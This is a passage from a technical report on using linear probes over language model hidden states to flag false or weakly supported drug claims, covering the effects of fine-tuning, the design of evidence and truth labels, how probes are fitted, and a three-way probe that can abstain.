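This is a concern for fine-tuning on drug information, because drugs in the same class are deliberately given similar names. Metoprolol, bisoprolol and atenolol, for example, are all beta blockers and share an ending. Teaching a model about a new beta blocker could plausibly corrupt what it had learned about the older ones, which are also the drugs a doctor is most likely to confuse with it. However, the experiment used places and countries, and still needs to be repeated with drugs.

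Fine-tuning may do less damage in practice. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data, factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the starting model. They also found two remedies. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, kept accuracy on old facts at 93%, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, limited the loss to about two points and still let the model learn the new facts. A builder can ask a vendor whether it used a similar method. Neither paper tested continued pretraining on billions of tokens, so the size of the effect in a model like Meditron is unknown.

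How well the monitor works depends heavily on whether fine-tuning erased the old fact. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may sometimes damage the model's recall of a fact without erasing it. A probe would have a fair chance of catching such an error, because the hidden states could still hold information that contradicts the answer.

### Lost skills and learned confidence

Medical training can also weaken general abilities, such as following instructions. Alkaeed and colleagues suspect this happened to MediChat-LLaMA3, which got 59% of one question set right, compared with 80% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the small models that D'Amario and colleagues tested drifted into invented conversations, fragments of computer code or emojis. But MediChat's name suggests it was built on Llama 3, not 3.1, so the comparison may not be with its parent model. The small models may also have inherited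 their odd outputs, since there are no results for their parent models. The experiment with known facts is evidence against a general rule that fine-tuning weakens a model. Overall, the evidence fits careless training as the cause better than it fits medical training itself.

A third suspicion is that fine-tuning teaches models to give confident answers regardless of their knowledge. The answers in a fine-tuning set rarely express doubt, and training rewards the model for reproducing them whether or not it had already learned the underlying facts. *PRISM* (2026) describes this as a push towards confident statements that the model's knowledge does not reliably support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier work in which fine-tuned models responded to questions they could not answer by imitating the training answers to other questions outside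 their knowledge. A medical model could therefore give an invented dose in the usual format.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) tests a remedy that sorts each claim in a training answer by whether the parent model had already learned it, then alters the answer accordingly. The resulting models hallucinated less and kept their broad abilities. This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because removing facts the parent model hadn't learned would also reduce interference.

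Kaplan and colleagues argue that confidence was not the main cause. If training on unknown facts had taught the model to answer whether or not it knew the answer, the random codes should have done as much damage as the realistic names, but they did almost none. However, the test used only questions the model could originally answer, and a habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions it could never answer. Each explanation may therefore account for different errors.

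Medical fine-tuning can bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy or move it further away. Alkaeed and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.89 but got 49% right, while its medical version averaged 0.60 and got 52% right. MedLLaMA3's confidence matched its accuracy less closely than Llama 3.1's did. It averaged 0.70 with 51% right, compared with 0.62 and 66% for Llama 3.1. These probabilities do not measure tone, because a model can word an answer firmly while giving it a low probability. A builder can check tone directly by asking the original and fine-tuned models the same unanswerable questions, for example about invented drugs, and counting how often each declines to answer.

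### When a medical model is still the better choice

Small models seem to gain most from adaptation, perhaps because they have the most left to learn. Local training material also helps. In *PeruMedQA* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma fine-tuned on Peruvian medical exams beat the original version and every other model tested under 10 billion parameters. On three of the exams, it also beat the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma by a point or two. Part of the gain may come from learning how Peruvian examiners write questions, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own vocabulary should test it on real notes as well as exams. Jeong and colleagues found little sign that general medical training teaches clinical shorthand. On one test of ambiguous abbreviations, with worked examples in the prompt, none of the ten medical models beat the model it was adapted from when every abbreviation counted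 equally.

Specialised models also seem better at recall and classification than at planning. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it beat nearly all the general models at telling specific disorders apart. But on management plans it scored 81.7%, well behind the best general models. A monitor for drug claims would mostly check treatment advice, which is a planning task.

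The other argument for small specialised models is privacy. In *Domain-Specific Pretraining of Language Models*, Kerner (2024) argues for them because the most capable general models cannot run locally, which is a problem when the data are sensitive. The loss in accuracy is large. On the step-by-step cases of Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 got 33.9% of diagnoses completely right, about five times the rate of the larger MedGemma. Microsoft AI reported in "Building Medical Superintelligence" (October 2026) that its MAI-DxO system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The study was published in *Science* that month.

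A hospital that must keep patient data on its own machines can also use a newer general model with open weights. One such model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 0.718 on the same step-by-step cases, compared with 0.606 for the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma. Qwen3-VL-32B needs similar hardware, and a builder can fit a probe to it just as easily, so it belongs in the comparison with the medical model and its parent.

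## Choosing what the probe should read: truth or strength of evidence

A probe learns the distinction used to label its training data, so its builder has to decide what "unreliable" means before labelling anything. A medical claim can be unreliable because it is false or because it has too little evidence behind it to rely on yet. False claims should be removed from the answer, but a weakly supported claim may still be the best advice available, and the clinician mainly needs to know how weak the evidence is.

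### False, weakly supported and overturned

"Zolpidem is indicated for angina" is plainly false, and nobody needs to grade any trials to establish that.

A recommendation to give children long-term antibiotics to prevent repeat urinary infections is harder to label. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) takes this example from Cochrane, which reviews the trials on a medical question and updates its reviews as new trials appear. In 2011 the reviewers concluded that the question still needed large, well-run studies. By 2019 they had concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small and resistant bacteria become more likely. A model that recommended the treatment in 2012 would have been roughly right, so the label "false" would have been wrong, but "true" would have hidden that the evidence did not yet justify the advice.

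Some practices have respectable backing until a trial overturns them. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) describes one example, thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In a 2009 trial, 1,265 patients received the stockings and 1,262 did not. Clots formed in 10% of the first group and 10.5% of the second, and the stockings caused more adverse events (in 5% of patients, against 1%).

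A truth probe should flag the angina claim, and an evidence probe should flag the antibiotics claim as it stood in 2011. Before 2009, the guidelines recommended the stockings even though trials in stroke patients were lacking, so there was little basis for a truth probe to flag them but good grounds for an evidence probe to do so.

### Can a probe read the strength of evidence?

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested this on 22 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The study drew 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources and gave 20,611 of them an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low. Twelve of the models were general, four were reasoning models, and six were medical: BioMistral, Meditron, OpenBioLLM, MedGemma and two sizes of Med42.

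A linear probe read the hidden state at the last token of each claim. Tayebi Arasteh computed an AUROC for each of the four grades against the other three and averaged them. The probe beat chance in every model, with a median AUROC of 0.718 and a range of 0.695 to 0.757. Probes trained on shuffled labels had a median of about 0.45.

The models did far worse than the probes when Tayebi Arasteh asked them to state the grade. Their median accuracy was 22.2% with no examples in the prompt and 21.8% with eight, compared with about 47% for the probes and 25% for random guessing. But always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the median probe, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The probes could learn how common each grade was from 14,425 training claims, which the models were not given. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because knowing the most common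 grade does not improve it. The probes still did clearly better on that measure, scoring 0.342 compared with −0.034 for the grades that models stated without examples.

Medical training did not reliably change probe scores. In Tayebi Arasteh's comparison, probes on medical models scored 1.2 percentage points lower than probes on general models, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison was loose because the general models included Llama 3.1 and 3.3 but not the Llama 3 models that Med42 and OpenBioLLM were built on, and Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, which MedGemma was built on. Larger models did not score better either. The highest probe score came from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which would be surprising if the probe were detecting medical expertise.

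### What the words give away

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a probe may only be detecting telltale words. Training a second classifier on the text alone can test this. Tayebi Arasteh's text-only classifier counted words and short strings of letters, giving more weight to those that were rare elsewhere in the collection (a standard method called TF-IDF). It reached an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe reached on any of the 22 models.

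Adding the hidden states to the word counts helped in none of the 22 models and lowered the AUROC by 0.056 on average. The drop suggests overfitting, since thousands of hidden-state values were added to a single score based on word counts. The hidden states may still have held information that the word counts lacked.

Tayebi Arasteh took pairs of claims with different grades and compared how often the probe and the word-count classifier ranked them correctly. The word-count classifier did better by eight or nine points, even on the pairs with the most similar wording. The probe beat a classifier that used only the claim's length, its hedging words and the rarity of its vocabulary, so it was detecting more than cautious phrasing. The correlation between the probe's score and the grade was 0.114 after adjustment for what the word counts predicted. Tayebi Arasteh reports that this was not significant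 in any model. That is puzzling, because a correlation of that size over 3,093 claims would normally be highly significant, so a small non-lexical signal may remain.

The probe also failed to transfer. The grades came from three grading systems, and a probe trained on two of them scored a median of 0.520 on the third, which is no better than chance. On clinical topics absent from its training data, the median was 0.580, but individual topics ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. The score of 1.000 is suspect because that topic's claims all came from a single source, so the probe could have reached it by detecting the source.

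These controls badly weaken the idea that a model "knows" how strong the evidence is but doesn't mention it. If it knew, its activations would presumably still indicate strong evidence when a different committee had graded it or a different author had described it. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that the signal is mostly vocabulary, but still describes the information as "present inside the model and absent from its output". That information is equally present in a table of word counts, so its presence doesn't show that the model knows how good a trial was.

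### Problems with the grades themselves

The negative results are also limited because most of these grades are poor measures of evidence strength. Trialstreamer, a database that software compiles from reports of randomised trials, supplied 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims. The software estimates how likely each trial is to have a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by that estimate and graded the top quarter moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. One example is the claim "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces", which doesn't show how well the trial was run. To grade it correctly, a model would have to recall the paper and then guess where the cut-offs fell. A model's failure to do so is weak evidence that it could not grade an ordinary treatment recommendation.

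Another source was the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, which publishes graded advice on screening and prevention. Its grade D means moderate or high certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. Tayebi Arasteh labeled grade D "very low" evidence, along with the Task Force's statements that the evidence is insufficient, but labeled insufficient evidence from the community health source "low". Mismatched scales may therefore explain some of the failure to transfer between grading systems.

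Of the 513 high-grade claims, 395 come from the practices that Herrera-Perez and colleagues catalogued, and all 395 are labelled "false". But the text of each claim summarizes the trial that overturned the practice. One summary is labelled "false" even though it correctly reports the trial's finding that lockable storage boxes did not reduce pesticide poisoning. The summaries have a median length of 130 words, compared with nine for the Task Force's claims, and many contain the phrase "This is a reversal of". Either kind of classifier could identify them from length or wording, without any information about evidence.

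It is also doubtful that the earlier evidence for reversed treatments should be called "high". The stockings, for example, had no stroke trials behind them. Some of the reversals are uncertain too. The reversal of the sleeping pill zopiclone is based on a comparison of 16 patients with 12. Of the 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, systematic reviews confirmed 53% and were inconclusive on 28%, and the rest had no systematic review.

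### Is evidence strength just truth under another name?

Grade and truth appear to be separate signals, so one probe cannot serve for both. In the full collection, the direction that tracked grade also predicted truth, with an AUROC of 0.842, because most of the high-grade claims were reversals labelled "false". Tayebi Arasteh therefore built a balanced set in which grade and truth were unrelated. On that set, the AUROC fell to 0.504, close to chance, and the grade and truth directions were at right angles.

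The right angle between the two directions is weaker evidence of separate signals than it may seem, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so they are within about a degree of a right angle. The grade direction also probably detected a claim's source rather than the strength of its evidence. Nearly all the low-grade claims in the balanced set came from one source and the high-grade claims from others, and a probe could tell the two grades apart almost perfectly (0.999).

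The study's only positive result for truth came from the low-grade claims, where a truth probe reached a median AUROC of 0.585 and beat chance in 18 of the 22 models. These claims came in matched pairs, such as "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo" and the same sentence with "decreases". This is a good design because the two sentences differ by one word. However, the result is based on 34 claims, while the methods section lists 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims for this group, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the 34 were evenly split, the margin of error for one model's AUROC would be about ±0.19. Agreement among 18 models adds little evidence, because they were all tested on the same claims.

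The evidence probe was poor at flagging weakly supported claims. It separated the two weaker grades from the two stronger ones with a median AUROC of 0.692 and an accuracy of 70.6%. Flagging every claim would have been more accurate, since 72.9% of the test claims were in the weaker grades. Tayebi Arasteh notes that a simple text classifier does about as well. A hospital with a closed model could run such a classifier, because it doesn't need hidden states.

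Truth is a better target for a probe than strength of evidence. A model can learn from thousands of sentences that a drug treats a disease, whereas an evidence grade is a committee's judgement about a set of trials. Where a guideline has graded a recommendation, the monitor can look up the grade and show it beside the claim.

### Why drug claims are hard to label

A short drug claim often has no single truth value, so choosing truth still leaves open how to label it. The phrase "is indicated for", which the DrugBank statements use, can mean that a regulator has approved the use or that doctors have good reason to prescribe the drug for it. An off-label use, one outside the drug's approved labelling, can fit the second meaning but not the first. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites an estimate that 21% of prescriptions by office-based US physicians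 are off-label. Kateel, Hegde and Holla (2025), in *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines*, found documented off-label uses for 292 of 486 essential medicines. Clinical guidelines included 64% of those uses, but only 11% had the highest level of evidence. Labelling all off-label uses false will therefore train the probe to flag standard care, while labelling them all true will include some with little evidence.

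Approval also depends on the country. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) examined 814 US approvals of treatments for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023. By the end of 2023, 271 (33%) had no European authorisation for the same use, but European regulators had refused only nine. The researchers conclude that companies never applied for most of the others, so a missing approval is not evidence that a drug doesn't work.

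Countries that approve the same drug can label it differently. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* compared South African labelling for 50 drugs with that of the foreign agency South Africa had relied on. The approved uses differed for 20 drugs, the dosing for 22 and the contraindications for 37. *A comparison of the labeling of antineoplastic and supportive medicines* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 cancer and supportive medicines and found that China, Japan and the United States agreed only 36% of the time on whether the label should carry a boxed warning.

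Drug labels change as well. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena for reducing the risk of preterm birth in some women, on condition that the company run another trial. The original trial had about 400 women; the later one had more than 1,000 and found no reduction (*FDA pulls approval of only preterm birth drug*, Becker's Hospital Review). The agency withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023 (Perrone, 2023, *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention*). "Makena is approved for preventing preterm birth" was therefore true in the United States for about twelve years and has been false since.

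Many claims leave out the dose or the patient. In 2013 the FDA cut the recommended zolpidem dose for women, which had been 10 mg (AASM, *FDA recommends lower dose for common sleeping pills that treat insomnia*). The updated label recommends starting women on 5 mg of the ordinary tablet and men on 5 or 10 mg, and lets either go up to 10 mg if the lower dose does not work (FDA, 2013). So "the dose of zolpidem for women is 10 mg" is true of the maximum dose but not of the recommended starting dose. The extended-release version has different doses. Sertraline is a common treatment for depression, but in a trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite, it did no better than placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease.

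Models also tend to drop conditions like these. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma recognised the change in 94.1% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 60.4%. The errors examined in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, included missing qualifiers, the wrong population and the wrong strength of recommendation. A single true-or-false label for a whole answer would hide such errors, so each condition needs its own checkable claim.

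### Whose knowledge the label records

Labels taken from a reference book record what medicine has established, which can differ from what the model has absorbed and the probe reads. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 had changed verdict. Vladika and colleagues asked eight models those 512 questions, and the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. A likely reason is that older reviews appear more often than recent ones in training data, as they do in OLMo 2's public training data, because they have had longer to spread across the web.

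Suppose a model has learned the 2011 conclusion about antibiotics for children, but the training label comes from 2019. The probe is then trained to classify a claim as true when the model treats it as unproven. With enough labels like that, the probe will learn whatever else separates claims labeled true from the others, such as topic or writing style.

One imperfect remedy is to ask the model each question several times in different wordings and record its usual answer beside the reference label. A probe is worth building only if hidden states reveal something that answers do not, and a probe trained only on the model's answers would learn to predict what anyone could find out by asking. The recorded answers are more useful for sorting claims. The safest training examples are claims where the model's answer matches the reference. Claims where the model consistently gives an outdated answer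 belong in a separate test set, which will show whether the probe's scores follow current medicine or what the model learned in training.

### Building a usable label set

Each claim should name the country, date, patient group and dose wherever they could change the answer. The truth label should be "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". When Vladika and colleagues checked 100 of their machine-made labels by hand, 92% were correct, and a common mistake was to confuse "refuted" with "not enough evidence". Someone with clinical training should therefore check at least a sample of the labels. Evidence strength should have its own column, and nobody should infer it from the truth label, or the truth label from it.

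| Claim as first written | What is missing | Usable version | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose of zolpidem is 10 mg | Sex, product, starting or maximum dose, date | On the 2013 US label, the starting dose of Ambien for women is 5 mg | Supported |
| Makena is indicated for preventing preterm birth | Country, date | In January 2024, Makena had FDA approval | Refuted |
| Sertraline treats depression | Patient group | Sertraline relieves depression better than placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease | Refuted; moderate evidence |
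| Antibiotics prevent urinary infections in children | Duration, patient group, date | On the evidence of 2011, long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children | Not enough evidence |

True and false claims should also match in length, style and source, and each drug and condition should appear equally often in both. For instance, a builder could pair "zolpidem treats insomnia" and "amoxicillin treats pneumonia" with the false claims made by swapping their diseases. Every word then appears equally often in true and false claims, so counting single words cannot tell them apart. The matched vitamin A sentences may lack this balance. If most trials report increases, "increases" will appear more often in the true claims, and a classifier that counts words can use that difference.

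The last requirement is a text-only baseline, which takes minutes to run. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), a study of reasoning steps, offers a good example. It trained two word-based classifiers using the same labels and train-test split as the probe, then compared the probe with the better one. The probe won overall but narrowly lost on one type of step, where stock phrases revealed the label, so a builder should compare results by type of claim as well as in total. The baseline can be hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

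A probe can pass this test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify which capabilities a request called for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-only classifiers. A similar test for drug claims would put false claims in the confident prose of a guideline and true ones in the tentative language of a small trial. If the probe cannot beat the text-only classifier on these claims, the classifier is the better choice because it is cheaper and works with any model.

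## Fitting a probe to drug claims

Once the claims have labels, the builder splits them into groups, runs them through the model, chooses which hidden state to read, fits a direction and tests it on claims not used in the fitting. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this on 16 models with Medical Indications, the dataset that the zolpidem examples come from. Their account is detailed enough to follow step by step and to criticize.

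### Building and splitting the claims

DrugBank describes each drug's uses in free text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took the first sentence of each description and accepted a disease only when two programs that detect disease names both marked it. They put each drug and disease into the template "[drug] is indicated for the treatment of [disease]". For false claims, they swapped in a random disease that shared no words with the drug's accepted ones. They also wrote claims with "is not", which reverses the label. The resulting 5,903 claims are split almost evenly between true and false.

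Some of the labels are doubtful. If the second sentence of a description names another use, the random draw could pick that disease, and a correct claim would be labelled false. One published example of a true claim is that PR-104 is indicated for tumours. PR-104 is an experimental compound, so the claim is true only in a loose sense of "indicated".

Negated claims keep the probe from relying only on how often a drug and a disease appear together in medical text. Pairs that often appear together usually make a true affirmative sentence, so a probe trained only on affirmative claims could classify them well by detecting the association. It would then also rate "zolpidem is not indicated for insomnia" as likely true. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about general topics such as cities and animals, then tested them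 on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1. A builder working with a small model should train on both forms.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used about 55% of the claims for training, 19% for calibration and 25% for testing, and kept all claims about the same drug-disease pair in one group. Otherwise a claim could be in the training set and its negation in the test set, and a probe that had learned something specific to that pair would appear to have learned a general rule. Their split still allows the same drug to appear in training with one disease and in testing with another. A hospital's monitor will be used on drugs that were absent from its training claims, so splitting by drug is a stricter and more realistic test.

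### Choosing the layer and the token

The builder runs each claim through the model once and saves the last token's hidden state at every layer, to compare the layers later. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, the states for all 3,849 training claims take up only about a gigabyte at two bytes per number.

A quick way to compare layers, used by Bao and colleagues, is to divide the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within each group. The layer with the highest ratio separates the groups best. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, counting from zero. In Llama-2-7B the ratio had a clear peak for only one topic, Spanish-English translation. A slower method is to fit a probe at every layer. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this for drug claims, the best layer for their own probe was between about a quarter and two-thirds of the way through the model.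 Their published scores come from the best layer for each model, so the scores are slightly too high if the same claims were used to choose the layer and to test it. Choosing the layer on separate validation claims avoids this problem.

Probes usually read only the last token, but this easily fails when other text follows the claim. In one test, a difference-of-means probe correctly scored a statement about a city as false at its full stop, but scored it as true (0.95) at a question mark a few words later.

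Drug names raise a separate problem because they usually span several tokens. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could identify a drug's pharmacological group in biomedical Llama models. Probes on single tokens did little better than chance, and probes on the sum of the tokens did best. The information was already in the embeddings, the numbers each token starts with before the first layer. A probe that succeeds at this task may therefore be detecting the name itself rather than anything the model computes later, and a classifier that reads only the text might do as well.

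### Two ways to find the direction

The simplest method averages the hidden states of the true claims (μ₊) and of the false claims (μ₋), and uses the line between the two averages as the truth direction w:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

score(h) = w · h + b, where b = −½ w · (μ₊ + μ₋)

h is the hidden state of the claim. The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results, and b places the boundary halfway between the averages. A positive score means the probe classifies the claim as true.

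Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. Both are larger for well-known drugs, and the second is also 4 higher when the claim is true. The average hidden state is (8, 8) for true claims and (8, 4) for false ones, so w = (0, 4) and b = −24.

| Claim | Hidden state | Plain score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, well-known drug | (12, 12) | 24 | 42 |
| True, obscure drug | (4, 4) | −8 | 26 |
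| True, average drug | (9, 7) | 4 | 2 |
| True, average drug | (7, 9) | 12 | 66 |
| False, well-known drug | (12, 8) | 8 | −26 |
| False, obscure drug | (4, 0) | −24 | −42 |
| False, average drug | (9, 3) | −12 | −66 |
| False, average drug | (7, 5) | −4 | −2 |

The plain score gets two of the eight claims wrong. It rejects the true claim about the obscure drug and accepts the false claim about the well-known one, because the second number depends on how well known the drug is as well as on whether the claim is true.

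The corrected score fixes this by using the pooled covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

In the example, each number has a variance of 11.33 and their covariance is 10. The corrected direction is proportional to (−15, 17), so the score is 17 times the second number minus 15 times the first, plus 18. This score removes most of the effect of fame and classifies all eight claims correctly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used this corrected version when they tested the difference of means as a classifier.

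Logistic regression finds its weights by trial and adjustment. It converts the score into a probability, p, and looks for weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

In the loss, Σ sums over the training claims, and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The last term penalises large weights. With w = (−1.5, 1.7) and b = 1.8, a tenth of the corrected values above, the true claim at (9, 7) gets a probability of 0.55 and the false claim at (12, 8) gets 0.07. Multiplying the weights and b by ten would raise the first to 0.88 and push the second almost to zero. Because every claim is on the correct side, scaling them up always lowers the first part of the loss, and only the penalty stops the weights from growing without limit.

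The penalty matters even more at full size. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate 3,849 training claims perfectly, even with shuffled labels, so its accuracy on those claims is not evidence that it works. With fewer claims than dimensions, the covariance matrix also has no inverse, so the builder must add a small constant to its diagonal or use an approximate inverse.

The choice of method can make little difference. Bao and colleagues compared logistic regression, difference of means, a small neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. On the more capable models, the four methods performed almost equally well in the negation test.

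### What a two-way probe takes for granted

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that these methods rest on three mistaken assumptions. One is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, so a claim that isn't true must be false. A model that has never encountered a drug has no basis for classifying a claim about it as true or false, but a two-way probe still assigns one of those labels.

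Another assumption is that the reference labels match what the model has learned, which may not hold when the labels are outdated, as with the Cochrane verdicts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that the probe's score is as hard to interpret as its labels. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model has conflicting information about the claim, or that the probe cannot separate true claims from false ones at that layer.

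They also object to reading only the last token. In "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina", the claim is neither true nor false until "angina", and the model may not carry the relevant information forward to the full stop. A good probe should not label the claim true or false before "angina".

To test the first assumption, they needed claims that no model could have learned. They broke real drug names into overlapping three-letter pieces, counted which pieces tend to follow which, and generated 500 new names from those counts. They then used a program and a web search to remove names that looked or sounded too much like real ones, which left 243. They made 131 disease names in a similar way and paired drugs and diseases at random to produce 1,000 claims labelled "neither".

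### A probe with three answers

Their own probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), treats each claim as a bag of tokens. The whole bag has a label, but nobody says which token carries the signal. They fit three versions, one to separate true claims from everything else, one for false claims and one for "neither". For the version that detects true claims, the steps are:

1. Fit an SVM to whole bags. Every token in a false or invented claim must score −1 or lower, with a penalty for exceptions. In a true claim only one token need score +1, so for a claim of n tokens the average score must be at least (2 − n)/n. For ten tokens that is −0.8.
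2. Score every token in the true claims. Relabel a token as positive only if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the disease name that completes the claim. All other tokens become negative.
3. Forget which claim each token came from and fit an ordinary SVM to the relabelled tokens.

A further regression turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The final stage, conformal prediction, determines when the probe should abstain. It calculates how badly each possible label fits the claim by taking the label's probability, subtracting the highest probability among the other labels, subtracting the result from one, and halving it. If a claim gets 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, the misfits are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. The probe keeps a label only if more than 10% of the calibration claims fit their own correct labels at least as badly. Suppose 400 of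 the 1,327 calibration claims have a misfit of 0.25 or more, but only 60 reach 0.75. "True" then gets (1 + 400)/(1 + 1,327), or 0.30, and stays. "False" gets 0.05 and drops out, as does "neither", which has a higher misfit. The probe abstains unless exactly one label remains.

On average, the surviving labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds only for claims drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so calibrating on DrugBank templates does not extend it to claims in discharge letters.

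### How the probes did on drug claims

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification, 0 for random guessing and −1 when every answer in a two-way test is reversed. They added conformal prediction to the difference-of-means probe and counted its abstentions as "neither". They also fitted a plain three-way SVM to the last token's activations. The table gives each method's average score on the drug claims across the 16 models, two of which are biomedical versions of Llama.

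| Probe | Reading the last token | Reading every token |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, abstentions counted as "neither" | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Three-way SVM, no abstentions | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| sAwMIL, abstentions left out | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Simply asking the models whether each claim was true, false or neither averaged 0.29.

The two-way probes confidently classify claims about invented drugs, but this explains only part of the difference-of-means probe's low score. A probe that classified every claim about real drugs correctly and every claim about invented drugs incorrectly would still score about 0.77 on this mix of claims. The difference-of-means probe must therefore also have misclassified or abstained on many claims about real drugs.

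The probe's near-total failure when applied to every token is less surprising, because it was trained only on final tokens and the test based its verdict on the most extreme score from any token. A word like "for" in the middle of the claim can produce a meaningless but extreme score. This failure matters for monitoring running text, but not for applications where the end of the claim is always known.

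sAwMIL outscored the plain last-token SVM because it could abstain. Its score of 0.87 excludes the claims it left unanswered, whereas the SVM answered every claim. When sAwMIL also had to answer them all, it averaged 0.79, slightly below the SVM's 0.82. The two were also close when trained on drug claims and tested on cities and word definitions, where sAwMIL averaged 0.76 without abstentions and the SVM averaged 0.74. For short claims with a known ending, the gain comes mostly from adding a third answer, and the plain SVM is easier to build. sAwMIL's added complexity is useful when the probe has to read every token.

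Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites, because their "true" and "false" probes do not point in opposite directions. The design of the probes could produce this result by itself. Suppose true claims lie at (1, 0), false claims at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, −1). True and false claims are then exact opposites on the first coordinate. But the probe that separates true claims from the rest by the widest gap has direction (1, 1), and the one for false claims has direction (−1, 1), which is at right angles to the first, because each probe must also exclude the invented claims. The finding is good evidence that something other than truth sets the invented claims apart, but weaker evidence about how models represent truth and falsehood.

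### A drug name the model has never met

A third answer is valuable because new drugs arrive after a model's training ends. Suppose a clinician asks about a drug approved last month, and the model's answer includes a made-up dose. A two-way probe has only learned to separate familiar true claims from familiar false ones, so its label for this claim may depend on the disease mentioned or on fragments of the drug's name. If it labels the claim true, the clinician sees no flag. A three-way probe could instead mark the claim as one the model has no information about, and the monitor could have it checked against a current drug reference.

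The published results may overstate how well such a probe works. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept real drug names only if a program called SciSpaCy marked them as chemicals, and kept invented names only if it did not. SciSpaCy could therefore tell real drugs from invented ones in this dataset without any language model. A probe could do the same by detecting that a name like "Alostat" doesn't look quite like a drug name. The six methods compared don't include a text-only classifier, which would have shown how much of the "neither" signal comes from spelling.

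Many real new drugs have names that end like those of older drugs, such as "-mab" for monoclonal antibodies. A model that has seen a hundred such names will process the next one much like the others, so the probe may treat the new antibody as familiar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing on facts from after a model's training cut-off. The builder could collect recent drug approvals, write true and false claims about them, and count how many the probe marks "neither". The builder should also test the probe on claims about old but rarely prescribed drugs, since a probe that marks all of those claims "neither" would send too many good answers for checking.

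### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can classify claims accurately by detecting something that merely accompanies truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad bring together five criteria from earlier work for judging whether it has found more than that:

- Correlation: the probe classifies new claims from the same dataset accurately.
- Generalisation: it also works on other subjects and wordings.
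- Selectivity: it withholds "true" and "false" from statements that are neither.
- Manipulation: pushing hidden states along the probe's direction changes the model's output predictably.
- Locality: the push mainly affects relevant words and leaves unrelated ones alone.

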